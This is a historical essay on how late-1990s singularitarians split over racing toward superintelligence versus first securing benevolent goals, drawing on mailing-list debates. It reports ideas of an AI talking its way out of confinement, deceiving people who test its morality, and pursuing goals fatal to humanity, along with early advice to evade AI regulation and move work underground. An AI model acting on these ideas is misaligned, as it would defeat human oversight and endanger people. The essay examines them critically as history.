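# How the singularitarians divided over speed and Friendly AI, 1998 to the 2020s

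## The mailing lists where the singularitarians met

The singularitarians were a small group of transhumanists who set out in the late 1990s to bring about greater-than-human intelligence. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and the capacity of the brain. Many transhumanists expected machines to surpass humans one day, but the singularitarians meant to make this happen, and at first they wanted it as soon as possible.

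Between 1998 and 2004 the singularitarians divided. Some, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think that a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's) would kill everyone unless its builders first worked out what goals to give it. Others heard the same arguments and kept trying to build one. It is puzzling that people with the same hopes and much the same reading came to support opposite policies, and that they argued in the open yet drew so little public attention until the 2020s.

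Seven people recur:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, nineteen years old in early 1999, who started the Singularitarian and SL4 mailing lists.
- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later ran a research institute at Oxford.
- Eugene Leitl, a chemist and a frequent poster to the transhumanist lists.
- Ben Goertzel, a mathematician whose company Intelligenesis was building an AI program, Webmind.
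- Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand who worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.
- Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the Extropy Institute, the transhumanists' main meeting place in the 1990s.
- Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer who later became the Extropy Institute's president.

### The Extropians

More founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell, later a law professor, at the start of the 1990s. "Extropy" was their counterpart to entropy. The institute's *Principles of Extropy*, which first took shape in the late 1980s, define extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. The principles prescribe no technology or policy, and they come with an invitation to revise them. But the people who gathered around them had a recognisable politics. *a double feature on the extropians*, a later account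 by an outsider, describes them as techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians.

The singularitarians met mostly by email. The archive behind *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* holds about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. The 2,000 includes everyone who ever posted, so there must have been far fewer regulars at any one time. Members included Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist; Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer; Robin Hanson, the economist; Hal Finney, the cryptographer; and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. Subjects included cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), Mars, morality and politics.

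### Vinge's singularity

The singularitarians took their name from an idea of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

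Vinge argued that the break would be sudden. Humans solve problems far faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads. A greater-than-human intelligence could do the same at much higher speed, and it could work on a successor more intelligent than itself, which would arrive sooner still. The statistician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought it might start from a computer, from a large network together with its users, from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the brain. He called the point at which existing models of the world stop working the "singularity", and later told critics that he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

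Vinge listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes and suspected that it might not be the most frightening one. He also doubted that the obvious safeguards would work. A confined mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competition would favour unrestricted machines. A legal ban would only ensure that somebody else built such a machine first.

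But he also wrote that people would set off the avalanche and had some freedom over the initial conditions. The essay supported two different conclusions, and singularitarians eventually drew both. One was that if the singularity was coming whatever anyone did, there was little to lose by hurrying it and perhaps something to gain by being first. The other was that people should get the initial conditions right before starting, if those were all they would ever control.

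Three other ideas come up constantly in their messages. One is the seed AI, an AI that begins below human level but can redesign itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next improvement. The idea was attractive because programmers would only have to build something able to start this process, rather than a superintelligence or even an AI equal to a human being.

Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer by scanning a brain in very fine detail and running an emulation of it. An upload on fast hardware would think faster than the original person, so uploading offered a route to a kind of superhuman intelligence even if nobody ever understood how intelligence works.

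Molecular nanotechnology, as Drexler conceived it, consists of machines that build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. Its enthusiasts expected material abundance and the repair of ageing bodies. They also expected weapons against which there might be no defence, and in the 1990s these weapons frightened singularitarians more than AI did.

### The argument of September 1998

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea. As he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he tried to fix this by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. He published the 13 comments he received, along with Vinge's answers, and then opened the discussion to everyone on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Bostrom, More and Yudkowsky sent comments. The invitees included Leitl, Minsky, Good and the physicist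 Freeman Dyson.

Several commenters doubted that there would be a singularity at all. Max More had no trouble believing in human-level AI, but he questioned whether superintelligence would quickly follow and whether it would then change everything within days or weeks. He argued that even a very clever machine would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and institutions, so he expected progress to speed up without any sharp break. Hanson made a similar argument from economics, saying that people make the easiest improvements first, and that as engineers become more capable, their design problems become harder too. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, thought it highly questionable that intelligent machines would take over the areas of life that humans care about dominating.

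Vinge conceded a good deal of this. In his reply to More, he imagined an essayist in 2050 explaining why the singularity had never happened by citing "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". This law states that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same fixed amount, and large systems keep collapsing under their own complexity. Vinge did not claim that the law was true. But when he ranked the possibilities in the debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he put a very hard takeoff first, meaning a jump to superhuman intelligence too fast for anyone to adjust to, and "no Singularity" second, for the reason the law describes. He hoped for a soft takeoff, which would be slower and much safer. He feared a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first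 to build a superintelligence would win. He thought this might end in extinction.

Yudkowsky was at the other end of the range, and Hanson went after his arithmetic. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that computers now do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the sum

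2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

is finite, although the number of doublings is not. Hanson called this the nearest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, and then objected that history did not fit it. If the speed of progress depended on the total amount of thinking in the world, the tripling of the human population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time of computer hardware, and it had not. Nor did he believe that twice as many hardware researchers next year would halve it.

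Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the sum to illustrate feedback, not to forecast, and that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought as opposed to its speed. This did not refute Hanson's evidence, but that evidence concerned the effect of adding more human minds, and Yudkowsky's claim was about minds of a new kind, for which nobody had any data. His confidence had a different basis anyway. He believed in the singularity, he wrote, "Because I, personally, think I can do it." Given computing power equal to a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he expected to need less than five years.

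In his comment of September 1998, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have whatever values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and that greater intelligence would not by itself lead it to prefer a worthier purpose. He could imagine one whose only aim was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build it. He therefore saw the risk in the choice of goals, a point that mattered more later than it seemed to at the time. Yudkowsky held almost the opposite view, that a mind more intelligent than ours would be better placed to discover what is good, and that programmers who imposed goals on it would only make it dangerous.

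The two-week discussion settled nothing. After ten days Hanson concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that superhuman minds would bring big changes, and he gave up on a focused debate. Damien Sullivan, a regular poster, argued that the singularity had already happened, since firms and markets were doing things no single person could understand. Another contributor, Mitchell Porter, said he had listed the possibilities and decided between them by flipping a coin.

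### A list for people who wanted to act

Some members of the Extropians list were already setting up more specialised lists. In messages now filed under *Singularity mailing list*, also from September 1998, one member opened a list on the nature of superintelligence and how to achieve it, and another recommended a list on practical ways to prepare for and survive the singularity.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced to the Extropians on 5 April that the singularitarians would have their own mailing list, opening on the 11th. He wrote that its members were interested in bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible" and would use the list to share advice, money and contacts. He called the Extropians list its "original parent" and repeated three complaints about the older list: too little talk about what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too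 many poor posts.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to approve each subscriber himself, based on what that person could offer in time, brains, influence or money. He said openly that he would relax the standards for any millionaire with a passing interest, because the movement had plenty of brains but was short of money. Most posts were to be announcements. Members could reply to an opinion piece once, and its author could answer once. Anyone who wanted to continue after that had to write a new article or take the argument back to the Extropians. From the start, Yudkowsky's sample topics included comments on Goertzel's Webmind.

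He also drew up a list of forbidden subjects: philosophy, ethics, morality, whether a future was desirable in principle, and any question with no bearing on an immediate choice. Members could still briefly cite an ethical principle when opposing a specific proposal for immediate action. Yudkowsky considered the excluded questions entirely legitimate and referred them to the Extropians. The rule suited a working group that had already agreed on its aim, but anyone who doubted that aim had to say so on another list, which is one reason the early objections to speed are in the Extropians archive.

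SL4, the successor, covered a wider range of topics. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000, a few months before the founding of the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that supported Yudkowsky's AI work. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of attitudes to future technology. In *Re: META*, he explained that he had meant the scale to measure which ideas a person could consider calmly (exploring the galaxy, for someone at level two), but most people used it to describe which ideas fascinated them. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes SL4 as a direct offshoot of the Extropians list, for people who wanted to talk coherently about the most shocking ideas. The biggest of these was artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do.

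Existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) was an ordinary topic on SL4, but the list had a firm moderator. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) told prospective visitors that it was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced subjects over another round of the basics.

That message was an invitation to SL4's first online chat, held on a server lent by the Extropy Institute. By 2004 the chat room was open at all hours, usually with more than a dozen people in it. SL4 told newcomers that it was not affiliated with the Extropy Institute's room on the same machine, but that many of the same people spent time in both.

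## The case for building superintelligence as fast as possible

Yudkowsky had been arguing for speed for more than two years when he opened the Singularitarian list in April 1999. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled encountering the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knowing at once that he would spend his life creating one. At eleven he had expected to work on nanotechnology, but he now thought of it as a tool that a greater intelligence would produce.

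He predicted that nanotechnology would probably destroy humanity unless a superintelligence arrived first. He also argued that a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it, whatever its builders believed. If both claims were true, builders had no need to choose the machine's values, and delaying to do so would increase the risk that nanotechnology destroyed humanity first.

### A series that adds up to four years

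In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001) asks what happens if computing speeds double every two years and computer-based AIs start doing the research. This is a late version of an essay he was already quoting on the Extropians list in December 1996. In his answer, reproduced in the blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, he first says that computing speed doubles every two years. He then revises this to every two years of work, and then to every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the researchers experience them.

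The last version produces the series that Hanson attacked in 1998, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. After *n* doublings the AIs think 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, and the time that has passed is

4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years.

The first three doublings take three and a half years in total. After ten, the AIs are 1,024 times faster, and all the later doublings must fit into the last day and a half or so of the four years. Yudkowsky used the computing speeds of the day and an estimate of the brain's processing power to calculate that computers would match the brain in 2021, but said he would like to do it sooner.

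The four-year total depends on every doubling taking the same two subjective years. If each doubling took one and a half times as much thinking as the one before, the calendar times would be 2 years, 1½ years, 1⅛ years and so on, for a total of eight years. If each took twice as much thinking as the last, the extra speed would only offset the extra work, and computers would go on doubling every two years forever. Hanson was therefore questioning the assumption behind the whole result when he objected that design problems get harder as engineers get better. Faster thinking also does little to shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky came to allow for this, and his later plan avoided relying on new kinds of chip because their development would take place in "hardware time".

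Yudkowsky had never thought that speed was all that mattered. In a message to the Extropians list in December 1996, he defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it can understand and what it can invent. He imagined a step after which a mind would see directly everything its predecessor had needed to work out, so that it could take in all human knowledge at once, as people take in a picture. One such step would be a singularity for all practical purposes. He admitted he had thought of the idea in about thirty seconds.

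### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (1999) turned this into a programme in *The Plan to Singularity*. He first defined winning as bringing about at least one being of greater-than-human intelligence with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and losing as letting something destroy all intelligent life in the solar system. He counted a war with billions of deaths as at least a partial failure.

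To find the deadline, he estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, and he put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. On these figures, AI would come ten years too late, but he thought it was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, so a determined effort might close the gap. He ruled out uploading because its thirty-year gap was too long to close. He therefore set 2010 as the target date for a superintelligence and preferred 2005, though he did not claim that either date was likely.

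Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to war because nanotechnological weapons would lack the limitations that helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons. He expected governments and other powerful organisations to develop the military applications as fast as they could, try to keep them from everyone else, and use them for blackmail or attack. The war would probably kill most people, and possibly everyone.

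He also admitted he found it hard to picture how this would happen. He had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would take, and he did not know how governments would react. He relied on a couple of papers and a discussion on the Extropians list. This is thin support for the premise that made the rest of his argument urgent. Neither self-copying machines nor a superintelligence had appeared by 2010.

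Yudkowsky chose between policies by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding up the results. In one of his illustrations, one action leads to a nanotechnological war with probability 30% and to the singularity with probability 50%, while another leads to them with probabilities of 20% and 45%. He did not finish the sum, but if the singularity counts as +1, war as −1 and anything else as 0, the first action scores 0.20 and the second 0.25. The second is therefore better, even though it makes a singularity less likely. The method does not favour speed by itself, but it led Yudkowsky to do so because he treated war as the disaster and the singularity as the escape from it, and did not set aside a separate probability for a singularity that goes badly. He wrote that people could not "afford to be picky, at all," about which kind of singularity they got.

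He applied the same reasoning to quarrels within the movement. Some people might prefer a superintelligence that began as an uploaded human, thinking it would be nicer. He argued that even if they were right, they should not sabotage AI projects, because the fighting would delay both uploading and AI and make a war more likely.

### From a programming language to a superintelligence

Yudkowsky wanted volunteers around the world to build the core of the AI as an open-source project, as programmers had built the Linux operating system, because he did not believe that one team with a realistic budget could write a mind. Anyone would be able to use the code, read it and contribute improvements. He took encouragement from Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced original results in areas from game-playing to circuit design. He thought it was the only previous attempt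 at an actual mind, and that it had done rather well.

The volunteers would need help from business, so the early versions had to be useful. Yudkowsky proposed a product that would help programmers find bugs, maintain old code and write new programs more cheaply, and avoided the usual promise that AI would replace human experts. He noted that information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so a significant cut in the cost of developing software would attract companies. Once an industry had formed around the software, firms would improve the AI for their own profit, and the singularitarians could use the results.

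He laid out the work in stages:

- a programming language, Flare, that would make programs easy for other programs to read and annotate;
- Aicore, a shared AI architecture to which developers would add a module for each new subject, such as accounts or chess;
- a compiler that understood code well enough to translate and speed up any program, including the AI's own;
- a seed AI called Elisson, built from the best available version of Aicore and designed to improve itself past human level.

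He estimated that Flare would take six months to a year. Building an AI that could do something impressive would take two or three years, and gaining a substantial number of users would take at least four. That left six years for everything else if the project was to finish by 2010. He conceded that this schedule made the date on his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt a little unrealistic. To begin, he wanted about $100,000 in hand and the prospect of $300,000, enough to keep going for three years. To have a chance of beating the deadline, the project would eventually need hundreds of millions of dollars, which he hoped to get from rich people in Silicon Valley.

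Yudkowsky expected the last stage to be short. If Elisson showed flashes of real creativity on ordinary machines, its builders would quietly rent the best supercomputer they could find. He expected Elisson to pass quickly through the human level, because a mind that programs as well as a person can redesign itself, and he saw no reason for its progress to level off where human evolution had. It would then take over the project. With a microscope able to move single atoms, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins, it might develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days. Tiny machines would spread around the world, disable nuclear weapons and end the 150,000 deaths that occur every day. He warned that he was no expert on nanotechnology and might have this wrong.

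Yudkowsky still wanted a late version of Aicore to have a safe and fairly complete goal system, since by then the software might become more than a tool. But he worried much more about people interfering with the design. In his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is ready to run, and the directors of the organisation paying for it lose their nerve and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", after the rules that Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories. Yudkowsky thought that whoever understood the AI best should decide its goals, and for the moment he meant himself. He accepted that engineers might make mistakes, but considered a vote, a board or a government more dangerous.

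Yudkowsky thought a complete ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States, but he told his readers to resist regulation and to evade it if it passed. He advised them to keep copies of their work in several countries and be ready to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. He added that the project might have to go underground, with anonymous programmers submitting encrypted code.

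He was also careful about publicity. He wanted to recruit programmers and millionaires without alarming everyone else, and he thought that the singularity should perhaps happen without ever becoming a public policy issue, if possible. Articles for a general audience would leave out the most shocking ideas, but he forbade outright lies so that readers who later learned the whole story would not feel deceived. He doubted that the singularitarians could avoid public attention for long, because other people would spread the idea if they did not.

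There was also a fallback in case nanotechnology arrived first, with two preparations designed in advance. Some people might survive in space stations, and others might run a seed AI on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. Yudkowsky rated the seed AI as the most effective preparation, so even the fallback was mainly a plan to build a superintelligence quickly.

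### What a singularitarian had to believe

The word "singularitarian" originally meant someone who thought that technological progress would cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) changed it to mean someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. He wrote the text at the start of 2000 and revised it in April 2001, so the later version also contains remarks on Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay that way.

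He made four principles part of the definition. A singularitarian must take the singularity as a goal, act on that goal, expect the singularity to come from technology rather than from magic or destiny, and be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. The definition excluded anyone who hoped to become the first upload and leave everyone else behind, or who would count a rival's success as a failure. People who expected a superintelligence to exterminate humanity could still qualify, as long as they accepted that it would exterminate them too.

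The other five principles described what most members thought, and a member could reject any of them. Under the heading "Solidarity", Yudkowsky argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. He reasoned that people could not stay at their present level of intelligence forever, because within a thousand years somebody would build a greater mind despite any safeguards. Somebody would also build a weapon able to kill everyone. In his view, people could choose only which came first, and the greater mind was the better choice because it could at least have a conscience.

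He saw no benefit in waiting. A delay would condemn people now alive to die of old age, and he hoped not to lose any of his four grandparents. The force needed to impose a delay would drive the research into secret laboratories, probably those of rogue states or terrorists. Above all, he wrote, delay would leave humanity with the same basic options. This last claim is the weakest step in his argument, because if people could use the extra years to learn how to give a superintelligence good goals, they would face the same choice with better odds. He could dismiss this possibility only if he thought a superintelligence's goals would turn out well without human effort, or that nobody could influence them.

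He allowed that superintelligences might turn out badly. Even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, he wrote, they might still have reason to create it, since dying to make something better was less pointless than dying in a war or of old age. He did not claim to find this prospect attractive, but his case for building a superintelligence came with no promise that humans would survive.

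Under the heading "Nonsuppression", Yudkowsky opposed banning or regulating the development even of nanotechnology, the technology he expected to destroy the world. He argued that a ban would leave nanotechnology to outlaws and give politicians a reason to regulate AI next. It would also divide transhumanists, since for everyone who wanted AI and feared nanotechnology there was probably someone who wanted nanotechnology and feared AI. He did not trust his own judgement enough to decide what others could invent, and he thought AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide. He made an exception for stopping the spread of dangerous technologies that already existed, such as nuclear weapons. Otherwise, he thought singularitarians could respond to a dangerous technology only by finishing a better one first.

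### The argument from meaning

Yudkowsky's confidence about the goals of a superintelligence came from an argument about the meaning of life. In his message of December 1996, he began by observing that people pursue most ordinary goals for the sake of something else. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. The chain ends at a dislike of itching, which is a product of evolution and has no justification. If life has a meaning, he argued, it must be a goal that justifies itself. It would then hold for every mind, just as an explanation of consciousness would have to hold for every conscious being. A superintelligence would question all its goals as a matter of course, and so would start looking for this one. Humans had not found it, and he proposed that in the meantime they adopt the "Interim Meaning" of finding it through the singularity.

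Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, restated the argument as an expected utility calculation, the method he had used to compare futures. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility adds the same amount to the value of every action and drops out of the comparison. People can therefore act as though life has a meaning. Since they have failed to discover it, they should build something intelligent enough to do so.

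Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose there is a 90% chance that life has no meaning, in which case everything is worth 0. If life does have a meaning, finding it and acting on it is worth 100. The chance of doing both is then 50% with a superintelligence and 5% without one.

- Build: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 100) = 5
- Do not build: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (0.05 × 100) = 0.5

Building superintelligence wins by ten to one. If the chance of meaninglessness rises to 99%, the scores fall to 0.5 and 0.05, but the ratio stays the same. Yudkowsky pointed out that a meaningless life could equally well count as 100 instead of 0. With the original probabilities, the scores would then be 95 and 90.5, which are 4.5 apart, just as they were when a meaningless life counted as 0. Only the difference between the options matters in such a calculation, but he had been thinking of utility as a kind of substance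 that a meaningless life lacked.

So the cancellation is sound, provided that "no meaning" makes every outcome equal. That is a large assumption, because many people doubt that the universe has a purpose and still care a great deal whether their children live. The argument has a more serious flaw in the case where life does have a meaning. The 50% figure depends on the assumption that a superintelligence that found the meaning would act on it, but it might fully understand what was right and still pursue something else.

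Suppose that such a mind would destroy humanity, with a value of −100, and that there is an even chance of getting one. The value of building becomes

0.1 × (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × −100) = −2.5,

against 0.5 for not building. With these figures, building is the better choice only if the chance that the machine will be moved by what it discovers is above 70%. The possibility that life is meaningless still cancels out, but it no longer helps, because everything now depends on a question about how minds work that the argument never addressed.

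The same gap undermines Yudkowsky's reply to people who feared extinction. As he reconstructed it, he had told them that they must believe either that wiping out humanity was right, for which they had no evidence, or that nothing was right, in which case they had no grounds for objecting to a superintelligence. He had left out the possibility that wiping out humanity would be wrong and the machine would do it anyway. Bostrom objected to this step in September 1998, when he commented that intelligence alone would not lead a machine to choose worthier goals.

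In 2008, after rejecting these views, Yudkowsky wrote that he had imagined "should" as something that would bind any mind that worked it out, and that he had not even thought to state the assumption. He was writing from memory, because he found his old writings too painful to reread. His 1996 message suggests that he had come closer to the problem than he remembered. In it he wrote that a superintelligence would be ethical "depending on" whether such a meaning could override its built-in goals. That is nearly the right condition, but he treated it as a reason not to build in rules like Asimov's, which might get in the way, and he ended by assuring the list that superintelligences would be ethical and would not kill anyone off.

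Yudkowsky explained that he had not looked harder because he had no time. He recalled thinking that, with so many lives at stake and nanotechnological weapons on the way, he had to go ahead with the best concepts available, without stopping to define "intelligence" or "meaning" exactly. The forecast of war therefore gave him a reason to leave the philosophy unfinished as well as a reason to hurry.

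### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky wanted a nonprofit because donors could deduct their gifts from tax and charitable foundations could give it grants. He ruled out an ordinary company because investors would insist on keeping the code secret and were unlikely to tolerate a business whose purpose was to end the human condition. He was very reluctant to found the nonprofit himself, since he thought he lacked the temperament and wanted to spend his time on the AI. The Singularity Institute began in July 2000. According to the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010), the early institute was essentially the SL4 mailing list, which had a small readership of transhumanists, Extropians and a few AGI researchers.

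The institute abandoned much of this plan. In a note at the top of the document, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute did not currently intend to use an open-source method, and that a private research team would now build the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the changes mainly to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. The institute kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected. About a year earlier, he had argued that a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, and the institute had not yet built anything to show that he had been wrong.

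He had also relied on open code to protect against the nervous directors of his nightmare scenario, since engineers who disagreed with the board could copy everything and start again elsewhere. If the work was private, they would need the institute's permission to take it.

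## Early objections on the Extropians list, 1998–1999

Other members of the Extropians list told Yudkowsky that his programme could get everyone killed, well before there was an institute to carry it out. Bostrom, then a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, wanted the builders of a superintelligence to choose its values carefully. A poster who signed as den Otter wanted to delay machine superintelligence until people could become superintelligent themselves.

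### Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 4–7 December 1998

Yudkowsky had told the list that nobody knew what the objective morality was, and that people should therefore create something able to find out. On 4 December Bostrom replied that this premise was probably false. People might lack certainty, he argued, but they knew a few simple moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. They might also know that it would be better if everyone now alive survived the singularity, and would then have to consider this when deciding how hard to push for the singularity. If waiting one year would greatly raise the odds of survival, he wrote, the right thing was to wait. His argument did not depend on objective moral truths, and a week later Bostrom (1998) told another member that he was not claiming there were any.

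Yudkowsky answered within about three hours. He would say only that there was at least a 90% probability that torture for fun was not right, though he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He argued that if it really was right to save the people now alive, superintelligences would see this and act on it, and that otherwise they would have no reason to, so humans did not need to offer their own guesses. He noticed that this left out the case in which superintelligences are not bound by morality at all. That would be a "REAL problem", he wrote, but he saw no way of finding out whether it was true "short of trying it", an experiment nobody could repeat if it went badly.

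He also said he did not care when the singularity came, as long as it came within a thousand years or so and humanity did not destroy itself first. He therefore judged Bostrom's one-year delay by its effect on the chance of a singularity, whereas Bostrom had asked how it would affect the chance that people survived. Because they used different criteria, they could have disagreed about whether to wait even if they had agreed on every fact about delay.

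In his next message, Bostrom distinguished moral knowledge from moral behaviour, which Yudkowsky had conflated. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but said it might not act accordingly, since some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He therefore argued that builders should give superintelligences strong moral drives, preferably tied to a moral system that set great value on human survival. He accepted "sooner is better" as a rule of thumb, but wanted as many precautions as there was time for.

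Yudkowsky (1998), replying on 6 December, called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that builders might choose the wrong values, or that two of the values might conflict and the AI might then remove the source of the conflict. He also asked Bostrom to define "human". If the definition was too rigid, a machine charged with preserving humans might keep them alive and endlessly screaming for billions of years, forbidden to upload or even to relieve their boredom. Yudkowsky said he would prefer a quick death. In his view, errors in the initial design would either cancel out as the AI developed or build up, with unpredictable results. He concluded that programmers should make the AI look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of them.

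Yudkowsky later used much of this as an argument for caution. A value that sounds harmless can have terrible results when a powerful machine applies it literally, and programmers cannot list those results in advance. In 1998 he saw this as a reason to leave values out of the AI. But a machine that looks for correct moral answers and acts on them also has a value, and programmers can get that one wrong too. They must decide what counts as a moral answer and make the machine pursue it. He wrote that he hoped and prayed the AI would converge on the truth, but he offered no evidence that it would.

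He put the chance that "coercions", his word for imposed values, could bring people to paradise when the alternative was extermination at 1%. Even this required a further step, because people who enhanced their own intelligence would be as dangerous as an AI. Someone would have to prohibit enhancement or impose the same coercions on the enhanced, and he thought that the second course would reduce the odds by another factor of 100:

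0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one chance in 10,000.

In March 1999 Yudkowsky described how superintelligences in general would treat humanity as a "fifty-fifty coinflip". His policy depended on the gap between that figure and the 1%, but he got the 1% by thinking hard about what could go wrong with programmed values and the 50% by admitting that he had no idea. If he had examined a mind without programmed values as critically, the 50% would probably have fallen too.

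Bostrom had added that, whether it was moral or not, people would want to make sure that superintelligences were kind to them and let them upload. Yudkowsky refused, writing that making sure of this would be as immoral as torturing children to death, and more certainly evil. The same day, another member, Paul Hughes, quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky said he would defer to a superintelligence's opinion even if he knew that everyone would die as a result.

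On 7 December, Bostrom (1998) answered the question of what would happen if the builders got the values wrong: "Then possibly we're fucked." But he thought the risk of endless screaming was slim. He argued that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by their moral terms and how they intended them to apply in particular cases. Builders would have to define a moral system that valued human survival and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. As a safeguard, they could add a clause that let humans or their descendants democratically overrule the system's other laws. Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom proposed to climb aboard while it was still moving slowly and "get into the driver's seat". He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence.

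He also offered Yudkowsky a reason to preserve humanity that did not depend on loyalty to it. Human life might turn out to have great moral value, and the universe had enough resources to keep some humans alive, so preserving them would guard against a moral mistake at little sacrifice. This is a good argument because it starts from Yudkowsky's own uncertainty about morality. If nobody knows the right answer, it is unwise to destroy something irreplaceable that might matter.

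Bostrom's argument was weaker on what the builders would have to do. By his own distinction, a machine can understand what its makers meant by an instruction without wanting to carry it out. He did not explain how to write that desire into a program, or how a seed AI could acquire it while still too limited to understand the instruction.

### Values in a program that rewrites itself

On 8 December Bostrom told John Clark, who thought hardwired rules would drive an AI insane, that he did not intend to use coercion. He wanted to choose superintelligences' values so that they would not wish to hurt anyone. They would then need no coercion, just as people with no wish to commit crimes need no police. Programmers on the list doubted that anyone could choose an AI's values in this way.

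Billy Brown (1998) asked him to trust the programmers. Brown argued that nobody knew how to build a superhuman AI, only how to make something that might develop into one. That program would consist of at least several hundred thousand lines of self-modifying code, and programmers could not write even simple, static programs without bugs. A fixed morality module would eventually break, or the AI would bypass it, while a module that changed along with the rest of the code would mutate unpredictably. The best anyone could do was teach the AI to deduce its own rules and hope that these included being nice to others.

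Hanson suggested that people create many AIs, watch how they treated one another in closed environments, repeatedly select those that behaved morally, and release them once their behaviour seemed stable. He expected evolutionary pressures to return outside, so he would trust the AIs only if the wider world also rewarded good behaviour. Brown replied that even a mildly superhuman AI would realise it was being tested and deceive the people running the test.

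On 7 December, Brown argued against building a seed AI if nobody could control it, a conclusion Yudkowsky had not drawn. He proposed instead a program that would stop running once it reached its single goal. It would have no module for thinking about its own thought, and it could write other programs but not recode itself while running. Such a tool would improve more slowly than a seed AI, but people could have it sooner and might use it to start human enhancement before an AI took over.

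Yudkowsky agreed with Brown that constraints would not last, but thought Brown's tool would be either useless or unsafe. He said that Eurisko, the program he most admired, would "collapse in a heap" without its ability to watch and improve itself. He also thought it was hard to say where self-awareness began. If two modules can examine each other, the program is already thinking about itself, whether or not its programmers intended this. These are reasonable doubts about a particular design, but they do not show that an uncontrolled seed AI is the better choice. To argue for that, Yudkowsky returned to the race against nanotechnology, whose deadline Brown did not believe in. Brown argued that even a fairly specialised nanotechnological assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle and would be very hard for humans to design.

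### RatioBot

Yudkowsky also had a more basic reason for thinking that programmed values would not last. He expected a mind to revise its goals as it became more intelligent, just as it revised its other opinions. Dan Fabulich had questioned this in early December. Another member had observed that a mind chooses a new system of values by the standards of its present one, and Fabulich asked why superintelligences would be exempt.

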